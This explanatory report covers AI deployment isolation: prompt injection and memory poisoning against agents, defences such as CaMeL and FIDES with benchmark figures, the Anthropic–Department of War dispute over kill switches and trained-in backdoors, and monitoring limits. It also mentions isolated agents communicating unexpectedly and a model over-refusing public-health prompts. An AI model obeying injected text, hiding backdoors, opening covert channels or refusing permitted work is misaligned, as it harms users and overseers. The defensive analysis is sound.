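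The same dependence extends to the provider's suppliers. Separate deployments may use the same serving software, such as SGLang, and the same make of GPU, so a flaw in either affects them all. Even rival AI companies can depend on one contractor. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three companies involved the same firm.

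The hospital can limit the damage by keeping a backup system, but a second copy of the same model on another server protects mainly against hardware failure. To protect against a bad update or an inherited flaw as well, the backup needs a different base model, serving software and update schedule. The hospital then has to test and maintain two systems, and its staff have to know the weaknesses of both.

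## Does separation hold when AI agents use tools, memory and the internet?

An AI agent can connect two deployments that share no machines, staff or model. If the hospital's agent reads a letter from the insurer and acts on its contents, the insurer has influenced the hospital's deployment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that works in a loop. In each round, the model reads the conversation so far and either answers or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Every tool result therefore becomes part of the text the model reads before choosing its next action.

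This is risky because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Suppose a letter from the insurer contains an instruction to attach all notes on the case to the reply. An agent might obey, though a clerk would find the request odd and ignore it. The agent could then send the notes, because it has the login details for the records and permission to send email.

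Memory can delay the harm. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent carries out the request correctly and sends the money to the attacker. Similarly, the hospital's agent could save a wrong filing deadline from one of the insurer's letters and rely on it weeks later.

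### How two separate deployments become connected

Suppose the hospital and the insurer run different models in separate buildings. Their agents could still exchange information in at least three ordinary ways:

- **A shared document store.** The clearinghouse keeps a folder for each disputed claim, which both agents can read and write to. The hospital's agent saves a working draft there, and the insurer's agent finds it in its next search.
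- **A connector**, a program that gives an agent access to an outside service. Both sides buy the same connector to the clearinghouse, and its maker runs it with a single login that can open every customer's claims. If the connector confuses one customer with another, either agent can receive the other side's files.
- **An email thread.** A doctor adds a remark about the weak points of a case to an internal thread. The agent later replies to the insurer and quotes the whole thread.

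None of these examples involves an attack. The hospital opened each route deliberately to get its work done, so containers and virtual machines would make no difference.

Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from late 2024 that lets any model work with any service that supports it. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge* that an attack that works against one MCP system can often be repeated against many others. They also warn that harmful text can persist in files shared by several agents and affect each agent that reads them.

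Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody meant to give them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

### Summaries of documents the reader may not open

Information can also cross a boundary inside one organisation. Suppose a hospital group owns a health plan, and one agent serves both. A manager at the health plan asks how this quarter's disputed claims are likely to turn out. The agent finds a memo by the hospital's lawyers, which the manager has no right to open, and reveals its main point by answering that the hospital expects to lose most of its appeals over heart devices.

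The usual way to stop a model from revealing restricted text is to filter by permission before retrieval. The retrieval store keeps a list of permitted readers with every passage. When a user asks a question, the software first excludes the passages that user may not open, then searches the rest for relevant text. The model never receives the excluded passages, so it can't reveal them.

The order matters because if the software retrieved the memo and only instructed the model to keep it confidential, the protection would depend on the model following that instruction every time, even when the prompt also contained an instruction to disclose the memo.

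The filter also has to use the manager's permissions. If the agent searches with its own login, and that login can open everything, the filter excludes nothing. If the agent posts its answer in a group chat, checking only the manager's permissions isn't enough, because other people in the chat may have fewer.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a cached result can survive after the person or agent has lost access to its source. If a manager changes jobs, for example, an access filter blocks the original documents, but an old summary may still be in the agent's memory.

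Zhou and Zhang also stress that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it elsewhere. Rovo, the AI assistant of the software company Atlassian, can read a company's Atlassian documents and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes a flaw, disclosed by the security company Varonis in August 2026, that could have let an attacker send that data out. A single crafted link could place the attacker's instructions in a user's logged-in session, and Rovo's own browsing agent could then send company data to the public web.

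The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher used a one-click attack on Rovo to extract a private access key from Confluence, Atlassian's document-sharing product. Atlassian has fixed both problems. Rovo stayed within the victim's permissions throughout, so an attacker could reach only what the victim could read. If the victim were a hospital lawyer with access to every pending appeal, the attacker could reach all of those appeals.

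### Keeping applications apart: IsolateGPT

One group of designs is meant to limit what can happen inside the agent. In *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), each application runs in its own process with its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an application and gives it the data it needs. If one application needs another, it sends a request through the hub in a fixed format, and the user must approve it. The programs that relay these messages are not language models, so instructions hidden in a message have no effect on them.

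In one test, a user gave a health application details of recent heart surgery and asthma, then asked a travel application to book a flight. Without isolation, the system passed the medical details to the travel application because that application had asked for "personal" information. With isolation, the user could refuse to share them, but then had to type in the booking details.

Wu and colleagues also tried 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. About 20% succeeded on a comparable system without isolation. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and every such request carried a warning. IsolateGPT therefore guarantees that an attack can't spread to another application without the user's approval. That guarantee is weaker if the user sees many requests a day and approves them out of habit.

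IsolateGPT completed the same share of test tasks as the ordinary system, including 95% of those that needed several applications to work together. About three quarters of requests took less than 30% longer than on the ordinary system.

However, Wu and colleagues leave attacks within a single application out of scope. If the hospital's email application reads a harmful letter from the insurer and replies to the insurer, the whole attack takes place inside that application. IsolateGPT asks for consent before sending an email, so the hospital would depend on a clerk to notice what was in the reply.

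### Separating the plan from the data: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents outside text from changing the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models.

1. The first model reads only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, extracts the reason for the refusal, looks up the patient's file, drafts a reply and sends it.
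2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the letter, the second model reads the letter and extracts it. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter stores the result with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

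An instruction in the letter can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program is never given the letter. Girrens and Wang point out that an attacker who can't change the plan may still supply a harmful value for it, such as the bank account number in a payment. The tags deal with this problem. For example, a policy could require account numbers to come from the hospital's own records.

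The second part of the guarantee depends on how good these policies are, and someone has to write them for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which is hard to analyse before it runs.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested CaMeL with four recent models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office tasks and plants injections in the material they read. The test used the benchmark's 21 tasks set in a simulated version of the messaging service Slack. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of them without policies, depending on the model, but only 4 to 6 with policies.

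The models resisted all the benchmark's attacks both with and without policies, so these attacks can no longer show whether policies help. Policies may still be needed against other attacks. Zhou and colleagues cite GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI that consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

Planning in advance also rules out some useful work. If the clerk tells the agent to "do whatever the medical director asked for by email", nobody can write the program before reading the email.

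### Labels that follow the data: FIDES

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines several sources, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. For readers, this is the intersection of the lists:

readers(summary) = readers(document 1) ∩ readers(document 2) ∩ …

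If doctors and lawyers may read one document, and lawyers and managers may read another, only lawyers may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES checks that every recipient is allowed to read it. This check solves the group chat problem, and it would have stopped the health plan's manager from receiving the lawyers' conclusions even if the search had found the memo.

But the lists shrink quickly. Suppose 100 people work in the group and each document is open to a random half of them. A summary of five documents would be open to 100 × (½)⁵ ≈ 3 people. In practice, colleagues tend to have access to the same documents, so the lists would shrink less.

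Trust labels cause a similar difficulty. One untrusted letter causes the whole conversation to be labeled untrusted, and the policy may then forbid the agent from sending or changing anything. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The main model receives only the variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If the task depends on what the text says, a second model without tools reads it and can return its answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

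A policy may treat a yes-or-no answer as safe, even when it comes from untrusted text, because it can't contain an instruction. Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer can still be important. If the question is whether somebody has approved a document for release, a false "yes" is enough to release it. A series of 20 yes-or-no answers can also distinguish about a million possibilities.

FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data can't go directly into a message that an unauthorised person receives. The agent's choice of actions can still reveal something about the data. If the agent files an urgent appeal when the patient's record mentions a certain condition and an ordinary appeal otherwise, the insurer can infer the condition from the type of appeal, even if the form contains no medical details. Noninterference would rule this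 out, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent to do anything visible to outsiders after reading confidential data. FIDES's guarantee also doesn't cover side channels such as timing.

In tests on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. Only 21 succeeded against FIDES without policies, and none succeeded when it had them.

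| Agent | Policies | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 84% |
| Ordinary | On | 42% |
| FIDES | Off | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 50% |

The averages give equal weight to AgentDojo's four simulated settings. With policies on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, and with OpenAI's stronger o1 model the lead grew to 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks the policies are meant to block. In the banking tasks, for example, users often asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

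### Successors from 2026

Several newer designs try to recover some of the lost tasks. ELBA, by Zhou and colleagues, has the agent write its programs in Haskell, whose type system can restrict what a program may do. Before a program runs, software rejects it if it breaks those restrictions, and an existing label library checks the flow of data while it runs.

Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the agent read data before deciding what to do next. But once the agent has read something, it keeps only the rights of that data's source. After reading the insurer's letter, the hospital's agent could do no more than the hospital would allow the insurer to do. An agent can avoid this by handing the letter to a second agent to read, so that only the second agent loses rights.

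The standard attacks had stopped working, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worst case in which any agent that read an injection followed it. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none of 735 succeeded with policies in place. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL.

SPA, by Girrens and Wang, extends labels to memory. The agent plans once for each request, before any tool runs. It sees only a description of each stored result, such as "invoice from Monday", and never the contents. When the plan uses a stored result, the result keeps its original label, so an untrusted account number stays untrusted in later requests.

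| Design and test | Tasks completed without label policies | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Slack tasks | 62–81% | 19–29% | None |
| ELBA, Slack tasks | 67–86% | 38–48% | None |
| SPA, single requests | 53% | 29% | None |
| SPA, series of requests | 63% | 35% | 0.2% |

ELBA's developers compared it with CaMeL on only 21 tasks. SPA's tests used different tasks, so its figures can't be compared with theirs. But in every row, the policies block a large share of legitimate work. Girrens and Wang explain that many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on outside information. The hospital, for example, can't answer a refusal without using what the insurer wrote.

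Other designs try to let agents do more within the policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on FIDES by having the agent plan with the policies in mind, so that it can avoid steps that need approval. *APPA* (2026) keeps the labels strict, but when it blocks an action, it searches for a permitted way to continue. *Flowsh* (2026) extends label tracking to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program. With Flowsh, completed tasks took 25% to 34% longer.

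Researchers have also made progress on stronger guarantees. Zhou and Zhang report machine-checked proofs of noninterference for LLMbda, a mathematical model of agents and their conversations. These proofs don't cover agents in use.

### What the labels depend on

These designs assume the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but someone may have forwarded it to others. At the hospital, someone would have to label decades of records, and a memo mistakenly marked as open to all staff would pass every check.

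The restrictions also have to stay in force when data moves from one system to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice alone. The system records this correctly, but then gives the agent a general permission to send email. The mail service accepts that permission and would deliver the summary to anyone. The same thing could happen at the clearinghouse if its software doesn't read the labels on documents. The insurer's agent could then open a document that the hospital's agent had labeled "hospital only".

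The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing how the agent does its work. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that analyses approved records locally with one that sends a larger set of records to an outside service. The second plan may require all of its permissions, so a check of that plan alone would find nothing excessive. The agent therefore has to compare alternative plans before it asks for permissions.

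If something goes wrong, the hospital can withdraw the agent's access to stop it reading more. The hospital then has to find the copies that the agent kept in its memory or passed to other agents with the work. It can't take back what the insurer has already received.

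## What is lost when a provider cannot see or change a deployment?

If the hospital runs its model behind an air gap to keep the provider from reading its appeals, the provider also loses the access it needs to notice a thief using a clerk's login, repair a fault that makes the model miss filing deadlines, or check that the hospital follows the usage rules it agreed to.

The problem became central to a 2026 court dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. The Department claimed that Anthropic could interfere with copies of Claude in military systems, and Anthropic replied that it couldn't even see what those copies were doing.

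### How the dispute began

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Since March 2025, the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's rules for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

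In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which shut it out of Department contracts and subcontracts. Newsday reports that the Department also cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, and that OpenAI then agreed to supply the military.

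The government defended the designation by citing what Anthropic might do during a war. AFP's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026) quotes a March court filing in which the government argued that the company "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during operations if it felt that someone was crossing its "red lines". In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael called the usage rules an attempt to gain an "operational veto".

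Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". Once the Department has installed a model in a secure environment, Anthropic's staff can't log in to change or stop it, and they can't see how the Department uses it. If engineers with security clearance work on an installed model, the Department decides whether to admit them and supervises their work.

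The government didn't dispute these facts in the California case, and its argument changed. On 17 March, Michael warned in a sworn declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

The California court also found that the usage rules for the Department are purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them on the Department's systems and can't directly observe whether anyone breaks them. The supposed veto would therefore work only if the Department chose to honor the contract.

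### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions or otherwise "manipulate" it |
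| Ruling | 27 August 2026: set the designation aside | 25 September 2026: upheld the designation, two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The California judge held that the 2010 law covers secret acts such as hacking, not an open disagreement about a contract. In Washington, the majority held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the point about back doors, which was that the Department can't go on using AI systems "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves whenever it trains a replacement.

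Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless that court or the Supreme Court rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

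### What a fixed model leaves open

Anthropic's reply refutes the claim that it could switch Claude off during an operation. However, a supplier can still affect an isolated customer through what it trains into the model beforehand, the updates it withholds, and the customer's loss of access.

Anthropic says it can influence its models' work for the Department "only prior to operational deployment". A hidden rule trained in at that stage would remain in the model after delivery, like the inherited backdoors described earlier. The Department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests. But tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model misbehaved on one in 100,000 prompts, a test with 10,000 random prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time. A test would almost never find a backdoor that responds to a single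 secret phrase.

This risk is real but not specific to Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had no evidence that Anthropic had planned any sabotage. Anthropic adds that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract. That is a good argument that no plot exists, but it does less to answer the fear that a company might turn hostile later.

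Its better argument is that the new contract term wouldn't have reduced the risk. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would have had the same opportunity to tamper with the next version. Yet the government told the court that it would have taken none of these measures if Anthropic had agreed, so it is hard to see the designation as a response to the technical danger alone.

Still, the Department can reasonably prefer a supplier that has no stated objection to part of its work, because testing can't rule out that a supplier has weakened the model for that work. Judge Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The California court agreed that the Department may choose any supplier it likes, but objected to the penalties that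 went beyond that choice.

**Withheld updates.** To correct a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one and the customer has to replace the old one, because nobody can patch a model like ordinary software. If the supplier stops delivering new models, the customer's model still works as well as it did on the first day, but it keeps every fault discovered since. This is what the majority in Washington meant by "amber," and it applies to the hospital too.

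On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agency had begun using Mythos in about April, after the designation, so the government was becoming more dependent on a supplier it had called a danger.

A customer can lose a model in simpler ways than through a back door, so the report isn't evidence of one. The President had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in the same month Anthropic suspended its top models after a US export control order. Several agencies cut off their own staff in February, within days of the President's order. A customer can therefore lose a model because of its own government's decision, even if the supplier wants to continue.

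The Department itself couldn't stop so quickly. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change, and the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that the military kept using Claude, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Anthropic argued that no real emergency could wait six months. The delay also shows how hard it is to remove a model once other software depends on it.

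### Why misuse is hard to see from one account

A provider that serves many customers can sometimes detect misuse that no single customer could detect. Suppose an attacker sends 2,000 requests through 20 accounts, 100 from each. The provider's monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, and it flags only 3% of the attacker's because most look harmless on their own.

Each of the attacker's accounts then has about three flags, while an ordinary account with 100 requests has one on average. But about 8% of ordinary accounts have three or more flags by chance, so among 10,000 ordinary accounts, about 800 would look at least as suspicious as the attacker's.

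If the provider can link the 20 accounts, for example because they share a payment card, it sees 60 flags where it would expect 20. That would practically never happen by chance. If each account were in its own isolated deployment, nobody could add up the flags.

In the attack on roughly 50 organisations mentioned earlier, software that examined each session separately would have missed the connection between the sessions.

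Zero data retention takes away part of this view. While the model is working on a request, the provider's software can still score the text and block it. Once the provider has deleted the text, however, it can no longer:

- compare a request with what the same customer sent last week
- search old conversations when researchers discover a new method of attack
- show a customer the evidence for a penalty
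- find out which past answers a newly discovered fault affected

Keeping only metadata would help with the last of these. In a leak like Cloudflare's, a provider that had stored the length of each prompt could count the requests long enough to trigger the fault, but it couldn't tell from those lengths whose text had appeared in the answers.

### Monitoring inside the customer's boundary

The provider can instead supply monitoring software that runs on the customer's side. Claude Gov has a limited version. According to the California court, its monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything or alter the model's behaviour. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

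A monitor like Claude Gov's can help a customer catch a thief or a dishonest employee if someone reads the scores, but it can't protect anyone from the customer itself. If the Department used Claude for mass surveillance, only people who work for the Department would be able to see the high scores.

The newer systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, described earlier, send the provider alerts that omit the customer's text. These alerts let the provider respond to a customer that breaks the rules, but sending them requires a network connection. A customer with an air-gapped deployment would have to export the alerts by hand and could withhold some.

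Local monitors also become outdated, because attackers invent new methods and a provider that never sees examples can't train the monitor to recognise them. A dishonest customer with the monitor on its own premises can also keep rewriting a forbidden request until it gets a low score, without anyone outside noticing the failed attempts.

**Aggregate reporting** reveals even less. Each customer might send the provider only a weekly count of flagged prompts in each category. Even these counts could be sensitive, since the provider might infer from a sudden rise that the hospital is investigating something. The hospital can hide the effect of any single prompt by adding random noise to each count. Under the differential privacy described earlier, with ε = 0.1 per prompt per week, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14.

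Suppose 100 hospitals report this way and the provider knows the usual totals. If a new kind of attack adds five flagged prompts at every hospital, the combined total rises by 500. The provider would probably notice, because the separate errors partly cancel out and the noise in the combined total has a standard deviation of only about 140. If the attack adds five prompts at just one hospital, the noise hides the increase. Aggregate reports can therefore show a widespread trend, but they are of little use against an attacker with a single target.

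### Who answers for harm that only the customer can see?

Suppose the hospital's isolated model cites a nonexistent treatment guideline in an appeal letter, the appeal fails and a patient goes without treatment. The model may have invented the guideline, the hospital's document store may have contained a bad file, or a clerk may have edited the letter. The hospital and the provider each have an obvious interest in blaming the other. All the logs that could settle the question are in the hospital, so the provider has no evidence either way.

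A sensible starting point is to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The provider should be responsible for defects in the model it trained, and for failing to warn about weaknesses it knew of. The hospital should be responsible for how it tested, used and supervised the model. The arrangement for Claude Gov roughly follows this division, since Anthropic supplies the model and the Department evaluates and approves it.

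This division works only if the evidence is preserved. The contract could require the hospital to keep its logs for a fixed period and, if serious harm occurs, to show them to an investigator whom both sides accept. Without such a term, the isolation that protects the hospital from the provider would also shield it from accountability for its own mistakes.

Until something goes wrong, a provider that can't see a deployment can learn about it mainly by asking, and even asking can be risky, as the Anthropic case shows. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to press accounts, this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. In his memo, Michael treated the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would let its software keep working. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario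 Amodei, had told the Department that the company did not object to that use, and the government identified no step Anthropic had taken to stop it.

People disagree about how far the provider's responsibility extends. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that officials accountable to the public must set the terms of war. It said in a statement that a company embedded in military systems can't reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". If officials must set the terms, they should also take the blame when a lawful use goes badly.

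Amodei agrees that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argues that a developer knows how its models fail and shouldn't supply them for work they can't do safely. Isolation strengthens this argument, because delivery is the provider's last chance to prevent a harm it foresees. Isolation also makes usage rules weak prevention, since the provider has to rely on the customer's word that it is following them.

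Henderson warns that if a government can penalise a supplier for declining to support a particular use, it becomes harder to hold the supplier responsible for the results of that use.

### Should different principals get different safeguards?

Anthropic already gives national security agencies different safeguards from everyone else. It says that its ordinary models may refuse to work with classified material, and that it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better.

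In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission. One set of safeguards doesn't suit everybody, because a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases in detail that a stranger with a new account may not have. In an isolated deployment, Anthropic would have learned of the refusals only if the agency had told it.

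The government holds that the law should be the only limit on what an agency does with a model. The advantage is that elected officials and courts set the limits, rather than each supplier. But this assumes that the law has kept up with the technology, and Anthropic says that surveillance law has not. Anthropic's position is that it can adapt most safeguards to the customer while keeping a few limits for everyone. It has never supplied a model to any customer without a usage policy.

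Looser safeguards also tend to go to the customers that providers can observe least. A hospital on the commercial service gets a stricter model and live monitoring, while the Department gets a more permissive model whose monitor Anthropic can't read. Someone who stole the Department's login details would gain access to the more permissive model, and only the Department could notice. A provider could ask for more monitoring in exchange for looser safeguards, but an agency with classified work will usually refuse. The provider then has to decide before delivery whether it trusts the customer.

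Giving opponents such as the hospital and the insurer different safeguards could also be unfair. If the provider let the insurer's model write refusals without citing evidence but made the hospital's model cite evidence for every appeal, it would be helping the insurer. Neither customer could discover this from its own deployment, so the provider would have to publish the safeguards it applies to each type of customer.

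## Who checks the separation, and what can the law reach across it?

The hospital can read its own prompts, answers and logs, but it can't open the insurer's account or search the provider's training data, so it can't verify that no information has passed between them. If the insurer's next refusal letter anticipates the hospital's best argument, the argument may have leaked, but the insurer may also have thought of it independently or got it from its own copy of the model. A team of biologists was in much the same position in autumn 2026.

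### The Copenhagen team's enzymes

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and picked out an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, along with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

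Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing its findings. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that, through extensions, Claude could reach parts of his working environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. The interview appears in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026).

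Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", as Hunt reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He worried that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. But he did not allege deliberate copying and said he couldn't demonstrate it, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

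According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to those transcripts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Mestre stopped using Claude anyway.

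The resemblance alone is weak evidence of a leak. Two groups that look for unusual enzymes in viral DNA can find the same one, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic's denial covers the two most obvious routes, but only Anthropic can check them. The denial also goes further than the company's consumer terms, which let it train on conversations unless the user opts out.

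Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter, or come close:

- Anthropic's account records would establish which terms applied to the team, whether it had allowed training, and when it sent the relevant text.
- An outside examiner could search the training data for passages from the team's drafts and for "jumbotrons", its nickname for the enzymes. The search would have to include later stages of training, where the material might have arrived in reworded form.
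- Access logs could reveal whether anyone at Anthropic had opened the conversations.
- The instructions and full records of the agents' sessions would help to establish how far people steered the search. Anthropic published one agent's remark that the DNA was "spectacular" because it could see the repeats "by eye". This suggests that the agent noticed the pattern in the data, but it doesn't explain why the agent was looking at that enzyme.
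- Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before the team shared its findings. If that model found the same system, the discovery didn't need the team's conversations. If it failed, we would learn less, because an older model may just be worse at the task.

Anthropic holds almost all of this evidence. The dispute could therefore stay open even if everything Anthropic says is true, unless someone both sides accept is allowed to examine the evidence.

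In the Anadolu interview that Sabah published, Mestre also asked AI companies for clear retention policies and explicit consent instead of vague defaults. He also wants a strict division between the data a model uses to answer and the data it trains on, and a way for users to audit which connected services an agent can reach. A customer could verify which services an agent can reach from its own account, but would need outside help to verify the division between answering and training data.

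### What security certificates test

Most customers get that help from certificates and audit reports.

**SOC 2** is a report on a provider's controls by an independent accounting firm, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the provider decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the correctness of processing. A Type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Providers commonly renew a Type 2 report annually.

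The provider writes the system description that the auditor examines, and can leave out a new product or exclude suppliers such as a company that rents it GPUs. The audit criteria are general and don't mention KV caches or training pipelines. To find out whether the report covers these, a hospital has to read the system description, which providers usually share only under a confidentiality agreement.

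Auditors also work from samples. If an auditor checks 25 changes to staff access and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. An auditor who examined a software release would typically check that the right people had reviewed and approved it. That check would not have caught Cloudflare's leak, which only appeared when someone compared a very long prompt with its answer.

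**FedRAMP** is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. On its traditional route, an independent assessor tests the service against 323 controls at the Moderate level or 410 at High. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider scans for known flaws every month, and an assessor retests some of the controls every year. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

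The controls come from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency, and two of them bear directly on isolation. SC-4 requires a system to keep one user's leftover data from reaching another user through shared resources. The Cloudflare leak was a failure of this kind. NIST's explanation of SC-4 excludes covert channels. A separate control, SC-31, requires the provider to analyse those, but it isn't in NIST's Low, Moderate or High baseline. A service can therefore meet any of these baselines even if nobody has looked for the timing signals described earlier.

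**Impact levels** are the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services, which the Defense Information Systems Agency assigns on top of a FedRAMP-style assessment. Unlike SOC 2, they specify who may share the machines.

| Impact level | Information it covers | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity information | Logical separation |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Logical separation |
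| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information and national security systems | In general, physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure on a classified network |

Even at level 5, two government bodies can share machines, separated only by software. If one agency were investigating another, neither could learn much from the certificate about what the other could find out.

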